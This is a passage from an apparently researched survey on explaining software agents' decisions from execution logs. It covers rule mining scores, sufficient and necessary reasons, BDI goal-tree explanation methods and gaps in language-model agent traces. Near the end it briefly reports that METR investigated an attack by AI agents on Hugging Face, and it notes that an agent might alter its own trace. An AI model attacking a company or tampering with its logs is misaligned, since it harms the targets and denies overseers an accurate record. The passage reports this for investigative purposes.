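| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.873 | 0.727 | 0.79 |
| Confidence | 0.85 | 0.849 | 0.785 | 0.82 |
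| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.824 | 0.855 | 0.84 |
| Support | 0.5 | 0.922 | 0.226 | 0.36 |
| Support | 0.4 | 0.874 | 0.346 | 0.50 |
| Support | 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.536 | 0.65 |
| Support | 0.2 | 0.770 | 0.697 | 0.73 |
| Support | 0.1 | 0.699 | 0.882 | 0.78 |

F1 rises from 0.69 to 0.84 as the minimum confidence falls, and from 0.36 to 0.78 as the minimum support falls. In both cases F1 is highest at the lowest setting tested, so the best setting may be lower still. An investigator might still prefer a stricter setting if a false explanation would do more harm than a missing one.

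In the first row, where the minimum confidence was 1.00, the miner kept only rules that held without exception in the log, but about one in ten of them were still wrong. With a minimum support of 0.5, the miner missed more than three quarters of the actual explanations, as would be expected if many of the firefighter's actions occur in fewer than half of its runs.

The two halves of the table are hard to reconcile. In the half that varied confidence, precision was 0.873 and recall was 0.727 at a confidence of 0.9, but the paper does not give the minimum support used. In the half that varied minimum support, also at a confidence of 0.9, precision was near 0.873 at a support of about 0.4, while recall was near 0.727 at a support between 0.1 and 0.2. No single support setting seems to produce both numbers, so something else probably differed between the two halves.

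More importantly, the researchers define recall in terms of actual explanations but do not say how they determined what those were. They may have read them from the context conditions of the 15 plans. In that case, the figures would measure agreement with the agent's program, which is a good standard. But the researchers would still have had to decide how to treat actions in the middle of a plan, which have no context conditions of their own.

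"Correct" could instead mean passing the two conditions described above. The researchers write that they obtained precision and recall by applying the mining algorithm together with their validation technique, which could be read this way. In that case, the figures would mostly measure how well the log agrees with itself. The researchers have published their data, so others could try to determine which meaning applies by recomputing the results.

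They also compared logs of different sizes and found a precision of 0.836 with 200 runs and 0.842 with 800. They conclude that log size does not affect performance as long as the log includes every possible behaviour of the agent. Researchers can arrange this with a synthetic agent, but an investigator who has only a real agent's log can't easily tell whether it includes every behaviour.

Alelaimat and colleagues recommend collecting more observations or mining again with lower minimums when an explanation is unsound or incomplete. Their figures support lowering the minimums only for incomplete explanations, because each reduction raised recall but lowered precision. An investigator who lowers the minimums to fix an unsound explanation should expect more unsound explanations.

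### Reasons that guarantee a decision

Including the action in the definition, as Shvo and colleagues do, still allows an explanation to contain unnecessary facts. If the open depot and the light lamp entail the booking, then so do the open depot, the light lamp and the flood, since adding a fact never cancels an entailment. To exclude the flood, the definition must also require that an explanation contain no unnecessary facts.

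Research on classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, has produced such a definition. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, treat a classifier as a function that takes a list of true-or-false facts about a case and returns yes or no. They define the following terms:

- A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and that would no longer guarantee it if any fact were left out.
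- The complete reason is the disjunction of all the sufficient reasons, that is, all of them joined by "or".
- A necessary characteristic is a fact that appears in every sufficient reason. Changing that fact alone always changes the decision.

The shop's agent is a function of this kind if we consider only whether it books a train for a delivery. Under its original rules, it books one exactly when it believes the depot is open and the item weighs under 20 kg. On the Tuesday of the flood, these two beliefs together form the only sufficient reason for the booking, and both are necessary. The flood cannot be part of a sufficient reason, because the two beliefs guarantee the booking without it. All four mined rules that included the flood therefore fail the definition, although each had a confidence of 1.

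Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions with a single sufficient reason. In one of their examples, a college admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of three things: a previous application, a high grade average or work experience. Susan, a first-time applicant with high grades and no work experience, is admitted because she passed the exam and has high grades. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are low. Passing the exam would have been enough with either his previous application or his work experience, so his admission has two sufficient reasons and the word "because" doesn't apply. The complete reason for his admission is that he passed the exam and had applied before or had work experience.

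A necessary characteristic can be the fact that an investigator most needs to know. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, describe another applicant, Luna, who passed the exam, has good grades and work experience, has applied before and comes from a rich town. Her college uses a more complicated rule, and there are four sufficient reasons for admitting her:

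- exam, good grades, rich town
- exam, work experience, rich town
- exam, previous application, rich town
- good grades, work experience, rich town

The rich town appears in all four reasons, so the college would have rejected her without it. The exam appears in only three, so she would have got in without it. Someone who knew only one of the reasons could not tell that she needed the town but not the exam.

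### Two sufficient reasons for one booking

Suppose the shop adds another rule below the original rail rule:

- Collection rule. Trigger: a new goal to deliver an item. Context condition: the coast road is flooded and the railway is collecting from shops. Steps: book the train, notify the customer.

The agent now books a train exactly when

(open ∧ light) ∨ (flooded ∧ collecting)

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Four yes-or-no facts give 16 possible situations, and in seven of them the agent books a train. Consider a day on which all four facts hold.

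The set {open, light} guarantees the booking because the agent books a train in all four situations the set allows, with the road flooded or dry and the railway collecting or not. Both facts are needed. Without "light", for example, the item could be heavy and the road dry, and the agent would not book a train. So {open, light} is a sufficient reason, and by the same argument {flooded, collecting} is the only other one. A mixed set such as {open, flooded} does not guarantee a booking, because the item could be heavy and the railway might not be collecting.

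The complete reason is (open ∧ light) ∨ (flooded ∧ collecting). It looks the same as the booking rule only because all four facts hold on this day. If the railway were not collecting, the complete reason would be only open ∧ light.

The two sufficient reasons have no fact in common, so there is no necessary characteristic. The agent could have lacked any one of the four beliefs and still booked the train. If an enabling belief is one that the agent had to hold to take the action, then this booking had none, and an explanation that cites nothing would be complete. The complete reason avoids this absurd result by listing both sufficient combinations.

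Darwiche and Ji also define necessary reasons in a way that covers such cases. They rewrite the complete reason as a list of requirements that must all hold, each as strong as possible:

(open ∨ flooded) ∧ (open ∨ collecting) ∧ (light ∨ flooded) ∧ (light ∨ collecting)

Each bracket is a necessary reason. The first one means that the agent would not have booked the train if the depot had been closed and the road had not been flooded. Darwiche and Ji show that necessary reasons correspond to contrastive explanations, which identify the smallest changes that could have led to a different decision. For this booking, each such change involves two facts.

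These definitions concern what the agent would do in each situation, not how it decides. If the interpreter tries the rules in order, it takes the original rail rule on this day and never tests the collection rule. It then uses only the beliefs about the depot and the weight, although the complete reason also includes the flood and the collection service. An investigator needs the complete reason to learn what the agent would have done in a different situation, and also needs the order of the rules to learn which beliefs it used on this day.

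### What the method needs that a log lacks

To show that a set of facts is sufficient, one has to know what the agent would do in every situation in which those facts hold, including situations that never arose. A log contains only the ones that did. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, use a function of the same form as the shop's new rules to show how this can mislead. With the shop's facts in place of their variables, their sample of six cases looks like this:

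| Day | Depot open | Item under 20 kg | Road flooded | Railway collecting | Train booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose an investigator has only this table and wants to explain the booking on day 5. The set {flooded, collecting} correctly appears sufficient. But the open depot also appears sufficient on its own, because the agent booked a train on both days when the depot was open. The true reason includes the item's weight, which the investigator misses because the log has no day with an open depot and a heavy item.

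Explanations drawn from a sample can also contradict one another. On days 1 and 3 the railway was not collecting and the agent did not book a train, so in the table, "not collecting" appears to guarantee no train. "Depot open" appears to guarantee a train. On a day when the depot is open and the railway is not collecting, these two explanations would conflict. Cooper and Amgoud call the absence of such conflicts coherence. In their example, a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. These explanations conflict for the platypus, which does both. Cooper and Amgoud prove that explanations based on all possible cases are coherent, but that those based on a sample may not be.

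Some combinations are missing from a log because they are impossible, which causes a problem even for someone who knows the whole function. Suppose an agent books a train whenever the depot is open, and the café inside the depot is open only when the depot is. An open café then guarantees a booking, although the agent's rule does not mention the café. Cooper and Amgoud call such an explanation superfluous. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same cases and more. The open depot covers every day the café is open and also some days it is closed, so only the depot remains. This test requires knowing which combinations are possible, and someone who has only the log cannot tell whether a missing combination is impossible or has not occurred yet.

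Few logs could cover nearly every combination of beliefs. Twenty yes-or-no beliefs allow 1,048,576 combinations, and the firefighter agent's 1,000 runs could include at most 1,000 of them at any one decision.

Numbers cause a further difficulty, because an exact value is rarely what matters. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, discusses a classifier that says yes to a person aged 42 with a body mass index (BMI) of 28. It divides ages at 18 and 40, and BMIs at 25, 27 and 30. The complete reason is that the person is at least 40 and has a BMI between 27 and 30, which merely restates the case. Darwiche therefore uses what he calls the general reason, which may combine neighbouring ranges:

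(age ≥ 18 and BMI ≥ 27) or (age ≥ 40 and BMI ≥ 25)

This is much more useful to someone who wants to know what the decision depended on. It can also distinguish between classifiers that ordinary sufficient reasons do not. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) describes two classifiers that make the same decisions on some cases, with the same ordinary sufficient reasons but different general ones. However, the dividing points come from the classifier itself. The pilot agent's log has speeds of 135 and 161, and an investigator without the program would have to guess where between them, if anywhere, the choice changes.

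When the whole function is available, the remaining obstacle is computation. Cooper and Amgoud report that checking whether a set of facts is sufficient is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Darwiche and Hirth avoid much of this computation by first converting the classifier into a special type of logical circuit. They can then compute the complete reason in time proportional to the circuit's size, even if the number of sufficient reasons is enormous. Checking a set against a log is far easier, taking at most one comparison per fact and run, because it tests only whether the facts were sufficient in the recorded cases.

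An investigator who lacks the program may still be able to query the agent by presenting it with situations and observing what it does. *STACHE* (2025) explains agents trained by trial and error in this way. For a given situation, its algorithm searches for the surrounding region in which the agent's action stays the same, and for the smallest changes to the situation that alter the action. The algorithm needs no access to the agent's internal workings, but the investigator must be able to choose the situations the agent responds to.

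Querying also lets researchers score explanations against an exact answer key. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) gives small language models a decision from a known policy, in a task presented as work on an audit log. The models can check whether a set of facts is sufficient before answering. Because the policy is known, a separate program can list every minimal sufficient reason. The main score is the share of answers that exactly match one of these reasons. Other scores measure how many of the cited facts belong to at least one of these reasons, which is close to soundness, and how many more facts the answer has than the shortest reason. The evaluation of the firefighter agent has no comparable account of what made an answer correct.

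An explanation that exactly matches one reason is still incomplete when there are several. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) observe in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* that standard reinforcement learning methods may find only one minimal sufficient set of facts, or several redundant ones. They instead reward each proposed set for what the group of successful proposals would lose without it. In their experiments, this method recovers most of the minimal sets using only a yes-or-no verdict on each proposal. A log cannot supply such a verdict for a combination of facts that never occurred.

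All of these methods also require the decision to depend entirely on the listed facts. The pilot agent's decision does not, because something outside its code chooses between its two plans. If the pilot could hold the same beliefs it held on flight 2065 and still choose to go, then no set of those beliefs guarantees that it idles the throttle, so none is a sufficient reason for its decision to stop.

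## Explanations built from the agent's own program

An investigator with both an agent's plans and its log can read many of the reasons for an action instead of inferring them. In the lamp example, this takes one step, from the booking to the context condition of the rail rule. In larger programs, plans set goals that require further plans, so one action can depend on several context conditions and on choices the agent made much earlier.

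### Goal trees

Most algorithms that collect these reasons work on a goal tree, a diagram of everything the program allows the agent to do towards a goal. The main goal is at the top and the actions are at the bottom. At some nodes above the actions, the agent must complete everything below, while at others, called choice nodes here, it must pick one option. The shop's tree starts with a choice node, the goal of delivering an item. Its options are delivery by rail and delivery by van, each with the context condition of its rule. Below each option are the booking and the message to the customer.

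Harbers, Van den Bosch and Meyer (2010), in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, wrote four algorithms that explain the behaviour of virtual characters in training simulations. Each follows a fixed pattern, reporting the belief or goal at a certain position in the tree relative to the action. Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, compared three such patterns. For the train booking, they would give these explanations:

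- The goal directly above the action: "to deliver the lamp by rail".
- The enabling belief: "because the depot was open and the lamp was light".
- The next goal or action: "to notify the customer afterwards".

Thirty people judged explanations of 11 actions involved in cooking pancakes. Explanations that gave the goal above the action did slightly better on average, but the researchers suspect that the best kind of explanation depends on the type of action. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, caution that this study and a similar one with 38 people were small.

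Each pattern leaves something out, so none gives a complete explanation. The third can also be unsound, because an agent does not always take one step in order to take a later one. A cook fetches flour in order to mix the batter, but the shop's agent does not book a train in order to send a message about it.

### Desires, beliefs and valuings

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, replace the fixed patterns with a general algorithm that gathers all the relevant factors in the tree. They use Malle's three kinds of reasons: desires, beliefs and valuings, which here are preferences for one option over another. Their example is an agent with three ways to get coffee:

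| Option | Condition | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Get a card (its own or a colleague's), go to the kitchen, get coffee | Bad, free |
| Ann's office | Ann is in her office | Go to the office, get a pod, get coffee | Good, free |
| Shop | The agent has money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee | Very good, expensive |

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, defines the explanation of an action X as a set that contains:

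- the goals above X, except choice nodes, because "get kitchen coffee" is more informative than "get coffee";
- the preconditions of X and of every action before it, meaning what must be true for those actions to work;
- the conditions on X and on the nodes above it;
- at each choice node above X, the conditions that failed for the options the agent did not take;
- at each choice node above X, a preference for the option the agent took over every other available option.

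The definition removes preconditions that the agent itself brought about. If pre(A) is the set of preconditions of an action A, only this part of it enters the explanation:

filter(A) = pre(A) minus every effect of an action that must come before A in the plan and did

The agent must be at the shop to get coffee there, but the explanation omits this condition because the agent went to the shop in an earlier step of the same plan. Strictly speaking, the omission makes the explanation incomplete, but it is sensible because the explanation still includes the beliefs that led the agent to go to the shop. The same filter would remove the decelerating thrust that the log miner gave as the pilot's reason for braking, provided the tree listed that thrust as an effect of idling the throttle.

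Suppose the agent gets its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card was also available, the agent had money, and Ann was out. Winikoff's definition gives six factors to explain why the agent got its own card:

| Factor | Kind | Source in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Get kitchen coffee | Desire | Goal above the action |
| It had its own card | Belief | Condition and precondition of the action |
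| A staff card was available | Belief | Condition on the kitchen option |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | Failed condition on the office option |
| Its own card over a colleague's | Valuing | Available option not taken |
| Kitchen coffee over shop coffee | Valuing | Available option not taken |

The rule about earlier actions can add irrelevant beliefs to an explanation. Suppose the shop's agent must book transport and print a label, in either order, and prints the label first. Under the definition, the explanation for the booking includes the belief that the printer had paper, although the agent could have booked the train without printing the label first.

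The version in *Why Bad Coffee?* adds three kinds of detail. An explanation can include a later step that the action prepares for, as when the agent pays in order to get shop coffee. It can include an option that the agent tried without success, such as walking to Ann's office after she had left. If the programmer has labelled the options by quality, cost and distance, it can also give the reason the agent preferred one, for example that the shop has the best coffee and quality matters most.

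### Asking why the agent did one thing and not another

People often ask why an agent did X rather than some alternative F, called the foil. Winikoff treats the foil as a filter on the full explanation. Let A be the set of nodes above X that are not also above F. Let A⁺ be A together with the lowest node above both, where the two courses of action separate. Writing D for a desire, B for a belief and V for a valuing, the explanation of X rather than F consists of:

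- D: N, for each node N in A that is not a choice node;
- B: c, for each c in filter(X);
- B: cond(N), the condition on N, where N is X or a node in A;
- B: ¬cond(M), for each option M whose condition failed at a choice node in A⁺;
- V: M < N, for each available option M that the agent passed over for N at a choice node in A⁺.

The last two lines apply when the agent may take any available option. At an ordered choice node, the agent takes the first option whose condition holds. There the definition includes no preferences, and it includes an option's failed condition only if that option comes before the one the agent took and not before the one that leads to F. If the options can never be available together, the definition includes neither preferences nor failed conditions.

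An explanation of why the agent got its own card rather than a colleague's leaves out everything above the goal of getting a card, because the two actions diverge at that goal. Two of the six factors remain: the agent had its own card, and it preferred using it.

The filter is less effective when the foil is further away in the tree. If someone asks why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop, the definition keeps all six factors, because the two actions separate at the top of the tree. These factors include Ann's absence and the preference for the agent's own card over a colleague's, neither of which is relevant to the shop. The definition selects the right choice nodes but includes every option at them, not just the one that leads to the foil.

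Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes and compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations. The median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant once the full ones had more than about ten factors. The test did not check whether the factors were the agent's reasons.

### AgentSpeaX and the plans that ran

A goal tree describes what an agent could do, but an agent may use the same plan many times in one run with different beliefs. In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues therefore work from plan instances, each of which is one use of a plan in a run, with the actual values filled in. Their system is for agents written in AgentSpeak(L), the language that Jason extends, and attaches a time to each desire, belief and preference.

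Their test case is a cleaning robot that checks one location after another and picks up any garbage it finds. Asked why the robot picked up garbage at time 2, the system produces an explanation that includes these factors:

- At time 1, the robot believed there was no garbage at its location and pursued the goal of checking further locations.
- At time 2, it believed there was garbage, which met the condition of the plan for dealing with it.
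- At time 2, the condition of the alternative plan, that there was no garbage, failed.
- At time 2, it pursued the goals of taking the garbage, making sure it had picked it up, and carrying it away.

Without the times, the explanation would cite both a belief that there was garbage and a belief that there was none. The second and third factors are the same fact in two forms. The explanation would also grow with every clean location, because each check is a plan instance that contains the next one. If the robot found garbage at the fiftieth location, the explanation would include 49 earlier beliefs that there was none.

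Winikoff and colleagues say that their design makes these explanations faithful to what the agent did, but they do not prove this as a theorem. They also say that their simplifying assumptions may add factors to an explanation without making it incorrect, but an added factor that was not a reason makes the explanation unsound.

One assumption is that each step's name appears in only one plan instance. Both shop rules end with "notify the customer", so the programmer would have to give the two messages different names. Otherwise, on a dry day when both rules applied, the explanation for a message about a train could include the van rule's condition.

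The procedure for removing preconditions that the agent brought about also contains an error. Suppose the agent may notify a customer if the booking is confirmed or if the customer has asked for news, and the agent has just confirmed the booking. The procedure, as printed, handles the two alternatives separately. It deletes "booking confirmed" from the first, which leaves that alternative empty, and discards it. It then returns the second, so the explanation cites a request that the customer may never have made. A correct procedure would return nothing as soon as it found one alternative fully met.

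Winikoff and colleagues guarantee only that the returned condition, together with what the agent has already brought about, entails the original precondition. That entailment holds here, but it does not ensure that the agent believed the returned condition.

The explanation program runs and its code is public, but the paper describes testing it only on the cleaning robot. The researchers translated the robot's trace into the required format by hand because they had not yet automated that step.

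### Ex-Plan and the event that blocked the alternative

Davies and Esfandiari built Ex-Plan to answer the same kind of contrastive question, but it returns events from the log instead of a set of reasons. It takes four steps:

1. Find the plan that produced the action.
2. Find the plans that contain the foil, and choose the one whose trigger and context condition are most similar to those of the actual plan.
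3. List the requirements of the foil's plan that are not also requirements of the actual plan.
4. For each of these, find the last event before the agent selected its plan that made the requirement fail.

In the main example, a robot orders beer online, and its owner asks why it did not get one from the fridge. Ex-Plan traces this to the moment when the robot removed its belief that there was beer in the fridge. The formula for step 3 also requires that the robot is not already holding a beer. The paper does not list this requirement, but the omission makes no difference because the requirement was met and no event had made it fail.

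Davies and Esfandiari tested Ex-Plan on this robot and on two other examples, a cleaning robot that skips a crowded dining room and a car that turns left to avoid traffic. In all three cases, they wrote the program and knew what the answer should be. They do not prove that the method is correct in general.

The car example also shows that the last event to block a plan may be a poor explanation. Ex-Plan's explanation is that the car removed its belief that its route went right, which almost restates the question. The useful reason is the traffic report that led the car to drop that belief. Ex-Plan can sometimes trace an event back to an earlier cause like this, but only if the log connects each event to the plan that produced it.

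### The order of the rules

These explanations come from the same plans that control the agent, but that may not guarantee that they are correct. The lamp is a good test because the shop's agent tries the rail rule first. Only that rule applied on the Tuesday of the flood, while both rules applied on Monday, which was dry. The agent booked a train on both days.

If the manager asks why the agent booked a train rather than a van, the methods give these answers (leaving out goals):

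| Method | Tuesday (road flooded) | Monday (road dry) |
|---|---|---|
| Winikoff, with an unordered choice node | Depot open, item light, road flooded | Depot open, item light, rail preferred to van |
| Winikoff, with an ordered choice node | Depot open, item light | Depot open, item light |
| AgentSpeaX, adapted to Jason | Depot open, item light | Depot open, item light |
| Ex-Plan | The agent came to believe at 9:02 that the road was flooded | No event to report |

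The explanations in the first and last rows cite the flood on Tuesday, although the agent would have booked the train without it. The error in the first row comes from drawing the tree with the wrong kind of choice node. Ex-Plan cites the flood because the flood blocked the van rule, even though the interpreter never reached that rule.

Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that when both plans apply, as on Monday, an explanation needs a record of why the agent chose one over the other. The Tuesday example shows that this record can matter even when the alternative was blocked.

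The rule order is a cause of both bookings. With the rules reversed, the agent would have sent Monday's item by van. But the order is not a belief, so an explanation can include every enabling belief and still leave out why the agent used one applicable plan rather than another. Like the shop's interpreter, Jason takes the first applicable plan in program order, according to Winikoff and colleagues. The Jason version of their explanation method uses this order to decide which failed conditions to include, but it includes a preference only if it has further information about preferences.

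With an unordered choice node, Winikoff's definition derives a preference from the choice itself. If both options were available and the agent took the train, then by definition it preferred the train. An agent that chose by tossing a coin would also count as having a preference, as would the pilot with two plans for one emergency. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2011), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, dismiss explanations such as "she did x because she intended to do x" as useless, and a preference derived from the choice is not much more useful. The labels for quality, cost and distance in the coffee example avoid the problem only if the agent uses them to choose.

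### Missing beliefs and missing records

Suppose the depot does not open on Thursday, so the agent sends a light item by van. The rail rule fails because the agent has no belief that the depot is open. Ex-Plan has difficulty with this case because it looks for an event that made the requirement fail. The log contains no such event, since the agent never added the belief and so never removed it.

AgentSpeaX can handle this case because it checks all the beliefs the agent held when it selected the plan. It reports that the rail rule's condition failed, but not which of the condition's two parts (an open depot and a light item) failed. The wording also matters, since a condition can fail when the agent merely lacks a belief. "It did not believe that the depot was open" is correct, while "it believed that the depot was closed" may be false.

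Some conditions depend on beliefs that the agent derives from other beliefs. For example, a program might contain a rule that a room is dirty if it contains debris. Davies and Esfandiari warn that an ordinary log may not record when a derived belief becomes true or false. AgentSpeaX can work through simple rules of this kind, but not rules that refer to themselves or depend on the absence of a belief.

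All of these methods also rely on accurate logging. The explanation component in AgentSpeaX runs outside the agent and receives only the information that the agent reports. Luckcuck and colleagues propose an architecture that routes all of a robot's information through the part that makes decisions and explains them. They note that the behaviour of any component that operates separately will be hard to explain.

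An investigator who has the agent's plans can detect some logging errors. If the log shows that the agent used the rail rule at 9:05 but has no earlier belief that the depot was open, then either an entry is missing or the investigator has the wrong version of the program. Other errors leave a log that is consistent with the plans. Suppose the agent sends a heavy wardrobe by van while believing that the depot is open, and the logging tool loses the entry about the depot. Both of the rail rule's conditions then appear to have failed, although only the weight condition did.

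### Complete explanations and preferred ones

Even a complete explanation may not be the one people want. In the first study of the coffee example, Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations of the agent's choice. One followed Harbers's approach and gave the goal and the beliefs that enabled the choice, such as "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room". People preferred two others, one that combined a preference with relevant beliefs and one that compared the chosen coffee with the alternatives.

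Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, used a phone assistant that buys its user a bus ticket home, although the user usually walks or cycles. The fullest explanation said that no bicycle was available, that money was available, that the bus was the fastest option and speed mattered most, that the user needed a ticket to take the bus, and that the assistant wanted the user to be able to take it. The other four explanations left out parts of this:

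| Contents | Preference |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and valuing | Highest |
| Beliefs, valuing, desire and link to the next step | Middle |
| Valuing only | Middle |
| Beliefs only | Lowest |
| Beliefs and desire | Lowest |

Including a valuing had by far the largest effect, multiplying the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11. Including beliefs multiplied the odds by about 2.3 and desires by about 1.7, while including a link to the next step reduced them by more than two thirds. However, only the longest explanation contained a link, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link.

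Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that explanations limited to a single factor, as in some earlier work, are too short. The ranking supports this, since people preferred explanations that gave both beliefs and a valuing to those that gave only one. However, adding the desire and the link made the explanation less popular, so people did not always prefer longer explanations.

Explanations that gave only beliefs may have ranked low because they were incomplete. The missing bicycle explains why the assistant did not suggest cycling, and the money explains how it could buy a ticket. But only the preference for speed explains why it did not let the user walk, which was still possible. So the factor that people most wanted was also the one that these methods are most likely to infer from the choice itself, without independent evidence.

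Winikoff's 2026 study compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation. The analysis covered 104 people, who each read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. When people compared the two explanations directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two, and showed no significant preference in the other two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that readers may not have been thinking of tossing as the alternative.

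Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. People given contrastive explanations also reported understanding the system better, but in only one of the six scenarios. If there were no real effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time.

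Surprisingly, in two scenarios, people who received no explanation were significantly more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read the full explanation. Winikoff speculates that overly long or complex explanations may reduce trust and confidence.

This is consistent with Kulesza and colleagues' finding that completeness helped people understand a music recommender, because Winikoff measured trust, preference and how well people felt they understood the system, not how well they actually did. Someone investigating an accident needs the correct account, even if a shorter one would inspire more trust.

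A dialogue can avoid fixing the length of an explanation in advance. In *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022), two participants who may disagree about the agent's beliefs, plans and surroundings gradually reveal their versions of the trace to each other. A manager who wrongly thought that the van rule came first could discover the mistake after a few questions, without reading everything else the agent believed. However, the manager has to keep asking, and Davies and Esfandiari point out that the decisive fact may lie at the end of a long chain of questions.

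## Explanations from the traces of language-model agents

The methods for BDI agents start from beliefs that the agent's program has already separated and named. An investigator who wants to know why a language-model agent booked a train for the lamp must first decide which parts of its context window count as beliefs.

### Beliefs without a belief base

Text such as the weather report can reach the model without influencing the booking, and the model may not treat it as true. The nearest equivalent to a stored belief is a statement the model writes itself, such as "rail is safer", which may or may not give the real reason.

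Other beliefs may never appear in the trace. A language model may have learned in training that flooded roads often stay closed for days, and it can act on this knowledge without writing it down.

Without a plan library, the investigator also cannot use context conditions to notice that an entry is missing. No rule specifies what a language model must receive before it can call the rail tool, so a trace can lack an important input and still look complete.

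*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) lists an agent's beliefs among the things that should be open to inspection, along with its goals, plans, memory, tool use, policies and outcomes. A developer can copy the tool calls and outcomes directly from the running system, but would have to ask a model to write out the beliefs, and the answer would also need checking.

### What a trace may lack

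An ordinary trace can lack the model's reasoning, part of its context, the exact prompt and model version, and the random choices made in generating its text, all of which affect an explanation.

Providers may withhold the reasoning, and a summary of it includes only what was judged important. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools commonly record inputs, outputs and timing, but less often reasoning. A tool can observe inputs and outputs from outside the agent, but it can record reasoning only if the agent's software is built to expose it.

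Sometimes there is little reasoning to record. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, studies cybersecurity agents. The researchers set the reasoning models to a high level of reasoning, but two hardly used it. Another model did reason, but left more than three quarters of its visible commentary messages empty.

When a long run approaches the maximum length of the context window, the scaffold may delete old messages or replace them with a summary. A log of the shortened context then lacks text that influenced earlier steps, and a log of the full history includes text that was no longer in the model's context at later steps.

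The agents that UK AISI studied had a simple version of the second problem. At each step, the scaffold gave the model its earlier messages but not its earlier reasoning. Suppose the shop's agent worked this way, reasoned at 9:03 that the customer's street was too narrow for a van, and booked the train at 9:05. The model would no longer have had this reasoning when it made the booking, though someone reading the whole trace would naturally assume that it did. The reasoning could have affected the booking only through something the model wrote or did at 9:03.

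The exact prompt is hard to recover because it comes from several places. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that the benchmark used in a test provides the task, the scaffold adds tools and prompts, and the model's provider may add its own instructions. These instructions can conflict. In one test, the benchmark's instructions were to abstain in some cases, while the scaffold encouraged agents to return as much context as possible. Someone who saw only the benchmark's instructions would not know why an agent had answered at length.

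Providers can also update a model without changing its name, so a log should identify the exact version. UK AISI identifies the model that scanned its transcripts by name and release date.

The fourth gap comes from randomness in how a language model's text is produced. The model gives every possible next piece of text a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that with Tuesday's context, the model would call the rail tool in 70% of runs and the van tool in 30%. Then even a perfect list of inputs could explain only why a train was likely, not why this run ended with one. A log could include the random numbers, which would help an investigator replay the run but wouldn't give a reason for the choice.

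Even unusually full records are incomplete. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face. It had about 1,300 transcripts with unsummarised chains of thought, but a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing. An investigator also has to consider whether anyone, including the agent, has altered the trace.

### How a missing input limits completeness

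Let N be the set of inputs that enabled an action, and let R be the set of inputs in the trace. An explanation that cites only what the trace contains can cover no more than the inputs in both sets:

share of enabling inputs covered ≤ |N ∩ R| / |N|

Suppose the developer's standing instructions told the shop's agent to use rail for anything under 20 kg when the depot was open. The booking then depended on four inputs: this instruction, the request, the depot's opening hours and the lamp's weight. If the log omits the standing instructions, no explanation drawn from it can cover more than three of the four. A more careful reader or a better model cannot raise this limit, and the investigator cannot calculate it without knowing how many inputs are missing.

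The gap can also make an explanation unsound. Without the instruction, the opening hours and the weight look like routine details, and the flood looks like the obvious reason to avoid the road.

An investigator might guess the missing instruction correctly, but the trace would not support the guess. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish evidence in a log from material that an analyst constructs from it. For example, Watson, one of the tools they review, uses an agent's inputs and outputs to reconstruct reasoning that the agent might have followed. They conclude that later analysis cannot faithfully recover what the log omitted, and that the amount of evidence needed depends on the question. A list of tool calls can show whether the shop's agent messaged the customer, but not why it chose rail.

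Raza and colleagues list logging among the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under changes to the Act, the requirement applies from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). How much these logs help explain an action will depend on which of the action's inputs they include.

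### From a trace to a structured report

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, propose a method that uses only the trace. It does not assess whether the agent's final answer is correct. Instead, it compares what the agent treated as settled with what the trace supports. The method has six stages:

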